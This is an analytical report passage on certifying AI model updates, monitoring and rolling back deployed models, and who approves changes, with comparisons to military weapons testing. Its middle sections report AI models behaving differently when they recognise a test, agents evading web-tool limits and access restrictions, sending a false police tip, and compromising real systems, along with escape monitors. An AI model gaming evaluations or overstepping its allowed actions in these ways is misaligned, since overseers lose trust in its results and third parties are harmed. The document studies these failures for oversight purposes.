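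Suppose a developer wants to certify leakage below 5% and accepts a 5% chance of certifying an update that doesn't deserve it. If the developer fixes the number of samples in advance, looks once at the end and finds no leaks, the calculation is simple. An update that leaks exactly 5% would pass n samples with probability 0.95ⁿ. The developer needs the smallest n for which

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which is 59. All the samples must come from outside the declared scope, and they must be representative of real traffic.

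In practice, people check the results as they arrive and stop when the results look good. This gives a bad update many chances to pass. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir, a developer applied a standard test with a nominal error rate of 5% after every five samples. The developer wrongly certified 33% of updates that were exactly at the limit.

Their main method stays valid however often the developer looks. When there are no leaks, their formula reduces to

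(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

At n = 158 the left side is 0.0481, while at n = 157 it is 0.0503, just too high. The developer therefore needs 158 clean samples instead of 59. If one sample leaks, the requirement rises to 210.

Most of the extra samples are needed because the formula works for every possible limit at once, which lets the developer decide afterward whether to claim 5% or 2%. A developer may not need that flexibility. Usama and Qadir also give a test for a limit fixed beforehand, which still allows continuous checking and needs only 72 clean samples at the same settings.

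These numbers are small enough that cost does not justify skipping the test. But the resulting claim is weak. If a service makes 100,000 decisions a day outside the declared scope, an update could change 5,000 of them and still be within a 5% certificate.

Much tighter limits are also difficult because a model's decisions can vary even without an update. When the computer processed the questions in different batches, tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic changed 0.7% of Qwen's decisions and nearly 1% of Llama's. Until developers remove this variation, they can't certify leakage much below 1%.

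### How tolerances add up

A developer that updates its model every month will collect a series of certificates, each comparing one version with the version before. The safe assumption is that the leaks fall on different decisions, so the limits have to be added. Outside all the declared scopes, the current model differs from the original on at most

5% + 5% + 5% + ...

of traffic. After twelve monthly updates the bound is 60%. After twenty it reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything, even though every update passed. With a limit of 1% per update, the bound after a year would be 12%.

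The risk of issuing a false certificate also accumulates across updates. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the method requires more clean samples for each later update, and the tenth would need 267 instead of 158. Each audit should use fresh traffic, for much the same reason that military testers withhold their test sets from developers.

The total drift is usually smaller than the sum of the changes from each update, since several updates may change the same uncertain decisions. Usama and Qadir applied four updates in a row to each of their main models and measured the difference from the original.

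| Outside all declared scopes, after four updates | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change, without anchoring | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Actual change, with anchoring | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Bound from adding the four certificates, with anchoring | 12.0% | 17.6% |
| Bound from comparing directly with the original, with anchoring | 5.2% | 6.8% |

A developer should keep the approved model and test each new version against it as well as against the previous version, because the direct comparison with the approved model is much more informative. Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, officials likewise compare a modified weapon with the version that passed senior review.

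Direct comparison doesn't solve the problem of growing scopes. The declared scopes of the four updates together covered about 40% of the test traffic, and none of these bounds limits change within that share. A regulator that looked only at leakage could miss how little of the original approval remained.

### What a certificate leaves out

The method depends on telling whether two decisions are the same, which is easy when the output is a multiple-choice letter but hard when it is a paragraph. Usama and Qadir gave their models 2,000 open-ended chat prompts and had another model judge whether the substance of each response had changed. Rerunning the unchanged models in different batches changed 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's. Anchored updates changed 23% to 36% of responses, and updates without anchoring changed 40% to 51%. The method could not certify any update on these prompts,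 even with a 10% limit on changes.

This rules out a certificate for most of what people do with a chatbot, but some important outputs are closer to decisions, such as whether a model refuses a request or an agent deletes a file. On 720 unsafe prompts, the medical update changed 1.4% to 2.1% of the decisions to refuse, though anchoring made no measurable difference to that figure. A developer could reasonably test such decisions separately and use other methods for the rest.

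An average can also hide a large change in a small group of questions. One version of the false-facts update on Qwen leaked only 5.3% overall after anchoring, but it changed about 90% of the answers in a group closely related to the edited facts. A hospital might care about only one group, such as questions on drug doses for children. The developer would have to identify that group in advance and certify it separately.

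Above all, a certificate shows where an update changed decisions, not whether the update is safe. A medical update could leave every legal answer unchanged and still cause the model to give dangerous medical advice. Outside the update's scope, the method gives equal weight to a corrected spelling answer and a dosage that has become lethal.

Developers need other evidence about rare catastrophes, because ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million samples without a failure. Ordinary traffic may also contain almost none of the requests that matter, such as a skilled attempt to get help with a biological weapon. Developers have to search for those failures deliberately, and keep filters and other safeguards in place in case they miss some.

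Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite test can rule out an adversary that leaves a system alone until certification and interferes afterward. The proof assumes that the adversary can tell when certification has happened, keeps its access, and faces no further inspection. The model need not be deceptive, since the adversary may be an outsider who can alter the information the model receives. In a simulation of cooperating robots, this strategy led to commands that brought the robots too close together in 34 of 36 episodes after certification.

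A stricter test would not help, because there is nothing unusual to find during the test. Singh concludes that protection has to come from measures that continue after approval, such as further observation or limits on what an adversary can still reach.

### When a model recognizes the test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that models often say they recognize an evaluation, guess at its purpose and occasionally change their behavior in response. Recognition alone does not make the results wrong, because a model might also suspect a test during real work, or suspect one and behave no differently.

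The effect can even make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen studied how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than when they faced similar decisions in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions, so the models seem to have been responding to what the testers appeared to want.

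A small experiment on another company's models found a change in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior.

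| Share of runs in which the model cheated | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The update from 5.1 to 5.2 appears to cut cheating by 23 percentage points without the added line in the prompt and by 46 points with it, so one sentence doubles the update's apparent benefit. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task, so the difference between the figures matters more than their exact values. The added line also stated what the test was measuring, so the result fits what Hsu and Arnesen found.

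This is a particular problem for regression testing, which assumes that a test measures the same thing before and after an update. If the new version is better at recognizing the test, its score can improve without any change in how it treats users. Developers can check for this by running both versions with and without cues that reveal the test, and by comparing test results with behavior in real use. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two directly, according to Hsu and Arnesen. But developers can only make this comparison if they can see what a model does in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its results indicate several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends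 in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

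## Monitoring the fielded system and reversing an update

Some faults appear only in use, however carefully a developer tests an update. Someone then has to notice the fault and return the system to a safe state. The harm from fielding early depends largely on how long that takes and on what stays broken afterward.

### What to watch after release

A system's performance can fall even when nobody meant to change the system. In August 2025, Anthropic had bugs in how it served its models to customers. One of them degraded a small share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers for almost a month, with a growing effect in the final week, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2025). A customer who received a bad answer could not easily tell the bug from one of the model's ordinary mistakes, so finding it required comparing many answers over time.

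A system's surroundings also change. Suppose 5% of the hypothetical drone's training pictures showed dust, but 40% of the pictures from its camera now do. A monitor can compare those shares without identifying the objects in the pictures, so it works even if the unit never learns what it hit. But it only shows that conditions are unfamiliar, and the model may still work well in dust. The model may also fail against a decoy that looks exactly like the launchers in its training data, which this monitor would not detect.

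New uses can make an old weakness more serious. By 2025, many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier. A model's flattery does little damage when someone shares a birthday poem, but it can do a lot when someone asks whether to leave a marriage.

Unexpected behavior is the hardest to monitor because nobody has defined a measure for it in advance. Developers have to read complaints and model transcripts, or have another model read them, without knowing exactly what they are looking for.

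### The clauses in Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense deals with monitoring in several parts of Manual 5000.101. Besides the monitoring plan in each program's test strategy, the program manager needs a strategy to keep data from the field from harming the model's behavior. The manual also requires test organizations to:

- document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment
- enable "timely detection of data drift"
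- support monitoring of the fielded system, for example through automated alerts, automatic disengagement, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode

The drone might alert the operator when the share of dusty pictures passes a limit. Disengagement would stop the drone from attacking. In a safer mode, it might keep searching and tracking but need an operator's approval for each attack. Restoring the model from before the last retraining would help only if the retraining caused the fault. If the enemy has repainted its launchers, the earlier model will probably miss them too.

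These duties are sensible but loosely worded. The manual sets no time limit for "timely," and it gives alerts and reversion only as examples of what testers should support. A program could comply without rehearsing a return to the old version or measuring how long it takes. Since the manual does not cover generative AI, the clauses are at most a good pattern to copy for a language model.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar system that the company built for its own tests, a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, so the actions it detects have almost no time to cause harm.

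### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened in unusual detail for an account of a failed update.

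The fault came from training, where OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Most of the checks before release had gone well, as the table shows.

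| Check | What happened in April | What OpenAI promised afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Results were generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy | Add sycophancy tests and broaden the others |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought the model felt "slightly off" | Give such judgments more weight, even against good scores |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Improve the trials, and sometimes add an opt-in test phase |
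| Grounds for blocking a launch | Safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users | Let problems such as deception, hallucination and personality block a launch |
| Notice to users | No advance announcement, and thin release notes | Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations |

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The mistake is understandable, because a company that stopped an update over every vague doubt would release very few. But the positive results were less independent than they looked. OpenAI had used users' approval to help train the model, then counted users' approval as evidence that the training had worked. If people tend to reward flattery, that would bias both the training and the evaluation in the same way.

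OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. The company monitored early use over the following two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The episode lasted about five days, and the company took about three of them to be sure that something was wrong.

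That response was fast, and probably close to the best case, because the fault affected ordinary conversations and an enormous number of people could see it and complain. Its speed is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI would find a fault that affected one conversation in a million.

The company has since acted in line with at least one of its promises. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because of the model's behavior in alignment tests.

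### How long a fault can go unnoticed

In a much slower case, Anthropic disclosed on October 9, 2026 that on July 18 its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

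The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, labeled as spam, and it had never reached investigators. They called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic notified them 81 days after the tip was submitted, which includes the time it took to find the tip and then to tell the police. If the mistake had been more harmful, its victim would have needed Anthropic to do both quickly.

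The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, which seems fair for the tip. But the delay should worry anyone who plans to rely on monitoring, because a harmful form could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

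Even a deliberate search can miss a fault, as an earlier one by the same company did. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It missed a fourth case, from January, because the search had overlooked the set of transcripts that contained it. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found that set in August while gathering records for the outside evaluator METR, about seven months after the intrusion.

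Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic could do this only because it had kept the records. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, since a Claude model reviewing a transcript may overlook the same things that another Claude model overlooked when it acted.

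Once a company knows about a problem, it can often act quickly. In another case, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use its models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A faster response would have reduced the exposure very little, because nearly all of it came before the tip.

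By the time Anthropic disclosed the false tip in October, it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. This is disengagement in the sense of Manual 5000.101, applied to a whole class of tests. The classifier for escapes might not have stopped the false tip, because the model was doing tasks on live web pages, so its internet access was expected.

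### A military repair that arrived a day late

With a weapon, the repair can be the slow step. During the Gulf War in 1991, a small error in how the Patriot air defense system's software calculated time made it less accurate the longer it ran without a restart. GAO's 1992 investigation found that the Army had received Israeli data on February 11 showing that the radar was noticeably off target after eight hours of continuous running. The Army released corrected software on February 16, but it did not reach Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, until February 26.

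The day before, a battery at Dhahran that had been running for more than 100 hours failed to track a Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

The Army wrote the correction in about five days and then needed ten more to deliver it to a war zone. Restarting the system took only a minute or so and temporarily fixed the problem by resetting the error. On February 21 the program office had warned units about "very long run times", but did not say how long that was. A rule to restart every few hours would have been crude, but crews could have followed it immediately.

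A company that serves its model from its own computers doesn't have this delivery problem, but a drone that runs its model onboard may, especially if an enemy is jamming the radio link. In that case the safer mode has to be on the drone already, and the crew has to know exactly when to use it.

### What a rollback can undo

A hosted model is the easiest system to reverse if the developer has kept the whole old configuration. If the developer restores last month's weights but leaves this month's instructions and filters in place, users get a combination that nobody has tested. An emergency change has the same problem. When OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's instructions on Sunday night, it created another version and had only hours to check it. This was a reasonable stopgap, but a developer should not leave such a patch in place for months without testing it.

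Rolling back also restores the old version's faults. If the update had closed a security hole, the hole opens again. Other companies may have adjusted their own software to the new version, so rolling back subjects them to a second unannounced change. A developer should therefore decide before release which version it would return to and check that this version still works with the systems connected to it.

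A developer can't roll back a model after releasing its weights. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said of the GPT-4o episode that OpenAI could not have reversed the update if the model had been open source. The developer can publish a corrected model, but it can't make anyone install it. People who want the flaw, such as weak refusals of malware requests, will keep the old copy. Releasing weights is therefore a different kind of step from opening a hosted model to more users, even if both reach the same number of people.

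Some effects outlast the model that caused them. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Removing it stopped further downloads but did not reverse its effects on those systems. Likewise, someone who sent a relative an angry message with GPT-4o's encouragement still had to deal with the consequences after the rollback.

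Users can also keep their habits after a developer reverses an update. A doctor who has stopped checking a diagnostic tool's results will not necessarily start again when the developer restores an older, weaker version.

### Rollout speed and tolerable exposure

Since reversal undoes so little, the harm that happens before it has to be acceptable. As a rough guide,

failures before reversal = failures per day × (days to notice + days to reverse)

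A developer that can't tolerate the result should release more slowly, detect faults sooner, or not release. Rollout speed is the easiest of these to control. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The table shows how many of 500 million users would have a faulty update by the time the developer noticed the fault. The three detection delays are roughly those of the GPT-4o update, the contractors' access to Mythos Preview and the false police tip.

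| Rollout | Noticed after 3 days | After 14 days | After 81 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the first day | 500 million | 500 million | 500 million |
| Another 10% each day | 150 million | 500 million | 500 million |
| Another 1% each day | 15 million | 70 million | 405 million |
| 1% for 14 days, then another 10% each day | 5 million | 5 million | 500 million |

A slow rollout helps a great deal with a fault that someone notices within days. If the fault goes unnoticed for 81 days, a rollout that adds 1% of users a day still exposes most of them. Holding at 1% for two weeks is no better in that case, because the developer sees nothing wrong and continues the rollout.

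The table is also too kind to slow rollouts, because it assumes that a small group reveals a fault as quickly as a large one. Suppose that a fault occurs once in a million conversations, users report 5% of failures, and the developer investigates after 20 reports. About 400 failures must then happen before anyone looks, whatever the speed of the rollout. If each user has one conversation a day and the investigation and reversal take another four days, the two extremes compare as follows:

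| Users with the update | Failures per day | Days until 20 reports | Failures in the next 4 days | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 500 | 0.8 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| 5 million | 5 | 80 | 20 | 420 |

The small release still prevents most of the harm, but only by preventing failures that would happen while people investigate and reverse the update. The first 400 failures still occur. To reduce that number, the developer has to find the fault after fewer failures, by making problems easier to report or by searching the transcripts itself. The small release also has to last 80 days, and few companies run trials that long.

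OpenAI had tried its update on a small number of users before the release. Those users liked it, so a longer trial with the same measures might only have produced more approval. A small stage limits the harm from a fault, but developers will find the fault only if they use measures that can detect it.

Counting users can understate the risk from agents. In the case of the false police tip, one automated task reached a police department with no customer involved. A developer would do better to limit how many actions an agent can take on outside systems before someone reviews them, and to require approval for irreversible actions, such as submitting a form or publishing a package.

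Slowing the rollout is not enough if a single failure would be intolerable, such as the model giving someone usable instructions for a biological weapon. Monitoring might reveal that the model had given the instructions, but by then someone would have them. The developer has to prevent that failure before release or withhold the capability.

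## Deciding who may approve, waive or stop a change

Someone must have the authority to hold back an update, preferably someone who won't miss a deadline or lose sales by doing so. Weapons programs therefore divide the work among people with different interests, whereas most AI companies build, test and approve their own models.

### Builder, tester and decider

In an ordinary weapons program, the program manager builds the system and is responsible for its cost and schedule, independent testers report on how it performs, and the milestone decision authority decides whether the program moves to the next phase.

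The program manager is badly placed to judge the result because a delay counts against the manager immediately, while a weakness in combat may not appear for years. Schmidt and Guertin observe that program offices and contractors sometimes lower their own cost or schedule risk by accepting a higher risk that the system will fail in operation.

Congress created DOT&E, the independent test office, in 1983. According to a letter from members of the armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), the Senate voted 91 to 5 for the office after scandals over poor testing, including those over M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. DOT&E reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. If it classifies a report, it must also give Congress an unclassified version.

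DOT&E does not decide whether a weapon enters service. An unfavorable report makes approval harder to defend, but the deciding official can still approve. This is because testers with a veto would take the blame for every failure and none for the harm caused by delay, such as the deaths at Dhahran while the Patriot correction was on its way. The deciding official has to weigh both risks and needs an honest report before doing so. Congress needs to see the same report in case the official ignores it.

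### Missile defense under its own rules

In January 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld turned an existing organization into the Missile Defense Agency and exempted it from many of the usual checks. According to Government Executive's *Oversight of missile defense agency reduced* (2002), the agency did not have to follow the rules on detailed requirements for new weapons or report on program schedules and costs. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, would not oversee many of its tests. *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, by the watchdog group POGO, objected that a weapon normally needs technical requirements before the Pentagon can test it operationally and buy it.

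The agency's director also decided whether its major programs could move from one phase to the next, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2021). GAO noted in 2006 that the director could also decide when a cost change was significant enough to report to Congress. The official responsible for building the systems therefore also made most of the oversight decisions about them.

The president had ordered the first defenses to be in place from 2004. The agency met that date with a few ground-based interceptors, missiles that release a "kill vehicle" to collide with an incoming warhead in space. It then kept building while testing fell behind. The figures below come from GAO's 2009 audits, its *Missile Defense* (2012) and its 2020 audit.

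| Measure | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests of all missile defense systems, fiscal 2008 | 18 | 10 |
| Sets of test results that the director wanted for key decisions, fiscal 2008 | 6 | 0 |
| Flight tests of ground-based interceptors, two years to December 2008 | 7 | 2 |
| Cost of flight tests to confirm the enhanced interceptor | $236 million | about $1 billion |
| Enhanced interceptor ready for operational use | fiscal 2009 | fiscal 2013 at the earliest |
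| Share of each year's baseline tests carried out as planned, over about a decade | 100% | 37% |

The Missile Defense Agency kept much closer to its schedule for fielding equipment than for testing it. In fiscal 2008 it delivered all the planned radars, software and ship-based missiles, but no ground-based interceptors. In most cases it also reduced the evidence it would require before declaring a capability operational. That May it canceled an interceptor test because of a faulty component without consulting the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), which was concerned about losing data needed to check the agency's computer models. GAO concluded that nobody could yet determine how well the whole system performed.

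The enhanced interceptor is an example of the consequences. In 2004, the agency committed to producing it before finishing development of the first version. It delivered 12, even though both flight tests of the new design failed, and then halted deliveries in 2011. A program official expected repairs to ten interceptors already built to cost about $180 million, or $18 million each. GAO noted that every flight test of the ground-based system up to then had led to a change in the interceptors' hardware or software. Testing was due to continue until at least 2022, five years after production was supposed to end.

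The exemptions were only one cause. The president had set a tight deadline, hitting a warhead in space is extremely difficult, and the target missiles used in tests often malfunctioned. Even with the usual oversight, the F-35's builders delivered more than 1,000 aircraft before its simulator was ready. A supporter of the agency could also argue that a few interceptors that might not work would have been better than none if an attack had come in 2005.

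But the exemptions did make the problems harder for outsiders to see and correct. By 2009 GAO had been unable for six years to compare the agency's actual costs with a baseline, because the agency had never set one for total or unit cost. Congress could still refuse money, but it had little basis for deciding how much to refuse. Pagliano and O'Rourke had reported in 2006 that critics warned evolutionary programs could draw Congress into commitments that were hard to leave.

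Even after the failures, the department resisted making purchases depend on test results. In 2012 GAO recommended that the agency report the cause of a failed test of a ship-based interceptor before committing to buy more of them. The department agreed with GAO's six other recommendations but would not tie the purchases to that report.

In 2020 the Department of Defense moved the decision on whether major missile defense programs may advance from the Missile Defense Agency's director to an under secretary. It also required the agency to obtain independent cost estimates. Most of the changes matched GAO's earlier advice. However, the agency could still write some of its own operational requirements, and two of the three recommendations GAO made about this in 2021 remained open in 2026.

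Golden Dome, the new homeland missile defense program, may repeat some of this history. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in April, a senator noted that the program's manager, General Michael Guetlein, had received "extraordinary authorities". Congress had approved $23 billion for the program and required budget details in return. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Budget Data Still Lacking, Impeding Oversight, Appropriators Say* reports that the administration had not supplied them when lawmakers settled the fiscal 2026 defense budget. Missing cost figures were also among the first signs of trouble in the earlier program, though they do not yet show whether Golden Dome will work.

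### The argument that delay is an operational risk

Defense Secretary Hegseth has made speed the main aim of military AI. In a January 9 strategy (Department of War, 2026), he told the department's chief digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. The ability to do this is to be a "primary procurement criterion".

Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and is overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute and can escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. His list of obstacles includes security authorizations, contracting, and test and evaluation.

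He argues that waiting is dangerous too, because an enemy who adopts AI faster will win. He wrote that the department must accept "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. He also said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). He had made the same trade-off for weapons generally in November 2025, when he promised to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

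The argument has some force, because soldiers may get worse answers from a year-old model than from its successor, and the successor may also be safer. Hegseth wants to give operators AI and gather their feedback within days, which is close to what advocates of evolutionary acquisition wanted in 2001.

But the balance of risks depends heavily on what the model does. The strategy covers both a chatbot for three million military and civilian staff and AI agents for planning campaigns and carrying out attacks. If a new model writes a poor summary, somebody can correct it, and the department loses little by finding the fault in use. A mistaken target could cause harm that nobody can undo. The strategy sets the same 30-day goal for both kinds of use despite this difference in risk.

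The goal can also mean that a thorough test finishes too late. If a supplier releases a new model every 60 days and the department puts each one into service 30 days after release, each model is in service from day 30 to day 90. A 45-day test that starts at release would finish 15 days after the model entered service. A 90-day test would finish on the day the model was replaced.

The board's power is formally limited because Congress requires operational testing of major weapons by law. But the department itself set the retesting rules in Manual 5000.101 and the requirement for senior review of autonomous weapons, so the board appears to have the authority to waive them. Programs on the software pathway do not count as major programs, so much of the AI the department buys may depend mainly on checks that the board can waive.

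The board's position also weakens the separation of roles. The under secretary who runs it receives monthly progress reports on the department's leading AI projects, and the strategy measures those projects by how fast they deploy. The official who has to show speed can therefore also remove the checks that slow deployment. The missile defense director had a similar conflict of interest, although the under secretary, unlike the director, does not build the systems.

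### The case for an independent tester

Schmidt and Guertin, who each used to run DOT&E, argue in their 2026 paper that the Pentagon can already field software faster than it can test it. The Navy updated the combat software of its Aegis warships at sea in 2024. Under Replicator, a program for buying drones quickly, the Pentagon awarded prototype contracts in as little as 110 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under older processes. Schmidt and Guertin cite a 2024 study in which the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that the gap between fielding and testing was growing.

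Schmidt and Guertin worry most about the connections between systems. A drone may depend on a satellite, a command center and other drones, each with its own updates. In a Navy project called Overmatch, engineers quickly sent out a new capability over the air, but checking that it worked with everything else was slow and complicated. Schmidt and Guertin also describe troops who found out too late that a drone could not link with a Navy ship, and an AI guidance system that failed under electronic jamming. A supplier that tests only its own drone would be unlikely to find either problem.

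Their most interesting argument is that poor testing can slow adoption. Soldiers who receive a new tool with little evidence about when it fails may use it cautiously or not at all. If so, the department could deliver a model within its 30-day goal and still wait months for anyone to rely on it. Hegseth's strategy calls for measuring how much people use AI systems, so the department may eventually be able to check this.

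Schmidt and Guertin recommend automatic tests after every software change, limited "beta" releases that a team can quickly reverse, and counting sound results from developers' tests toward the operational assessment. They don't want to return to one long test at the end. Hegseth could accept most of this, and the main disagreement is over independence. Schmidt and Guertin want DOT&E, or an equivalent office, to remain free of pressure from programs and politicians, and they want Congress to require enough time for operational tests even if this delays first use.

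Their examples don't show how often undertested software fails, but the missile defense record supports their main point. A builder under pressure to deliver lowered the standard of evidence without asking the independent tester.

### Cuts to the test office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth reshaping Pentagon's weapons testing oversight office, cutting staff positions* (2025) reported that he also ended its contractor support within seven days and expected to save $300 million a year. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the deployment of weapons.

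The size of the cut depends on the starting figure. The lawmakers' letter quotes GAO's count of 126 authorized civilian positions. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office actually had 94 people, 82 of them civilians. A GAO breakdown published in June 2026 adds up to 89 civilian positions before the cut.

| GAO's breakdown of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
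|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian positions | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The number of programs DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs were removed because they had finished testing, merged or ended, not because of the cuts. GAO's breakdown implies that the office went from about three programs per civilian position to nearly six in June 2025 and just under four in January 2026. These ratios understate the loss because they leave out contractors. When contractor support stopped, staff lost access to a central store of test data for about two months.

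GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's ability to oversee testing. Staff told the auditors they had taken on more programs, sometimes in fields they did not know well. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO identified a risk but no weapon that had actually reached troops with an undetected fault, though a smaller test office would also be less likely to find one.

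The gap is widest for the rapid prototyping and fielding pathway. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this pathway, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more of them. The pathway lies outside DOT&E's formal mandate, and staff worried that the military services could use it to avoid operational and live fire tests. The reorganization also eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies.

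DOT&E's independence is limited because the Secretary of Defense controls most of its resources. Congress protected its right to report unwelcome results, but a secretary could still prevent a critical report by leaving the office too few people to write it. Congress has since required the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. GAO also asked whether DOT&E's director has enough authority over staffing, and whether the law should explicitly require oversight of rapid programs.

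The tester also has influence through publishing its findings, and the department has restricted that too. By July 31, 2026, the department had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to the letter. The lawmakers asked it to restore the reports and explain their removal by August 26. Without the reports, it is much harder for the public to check whether an official approved a weapon against the testers' advice.

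### When the supplier owns the model

A military buyer normally keeps a missile once it is delivered, but the supplier of an AI model may go on changing the model and could in principle switch it off. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

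That fact sheet accompanied the White House's June 2026 national security memorandum. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no company is able to "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

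This rule is stronger than a promise to give notice. But a supplier that runs a model on its own servers can still change it, whatever the contract says. To prevent that, the government would probably need a fixed copy on a network that the supplier can't alter. Officials could then test an update before accepting it, much as a configuration board does with a change to an aircraft.

The memorandum leaves agencies to decide which official approves a modification and what makes a modification material. A supplier that finds a dangerous fault might want to tighten a filter the same day. The government could regard the tighter filter as a repair or as a degradation, because it might block an engineer's legitimate question along with instructions for making explosives. The contract should therefore name someone who can approve an emergency fix within hours.

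Government approval may also be hard to combine with the 30-day goal. If officials have to approve each new model and are judged by how quickly they deploy it, approval could become a formality.

The memorandum requires agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year if it needs the company, but its head must report the exception to the White House within 30 days. Ending a contract punishes a supplier that made an unauthorized change, but it may also take the tool away from the troops.

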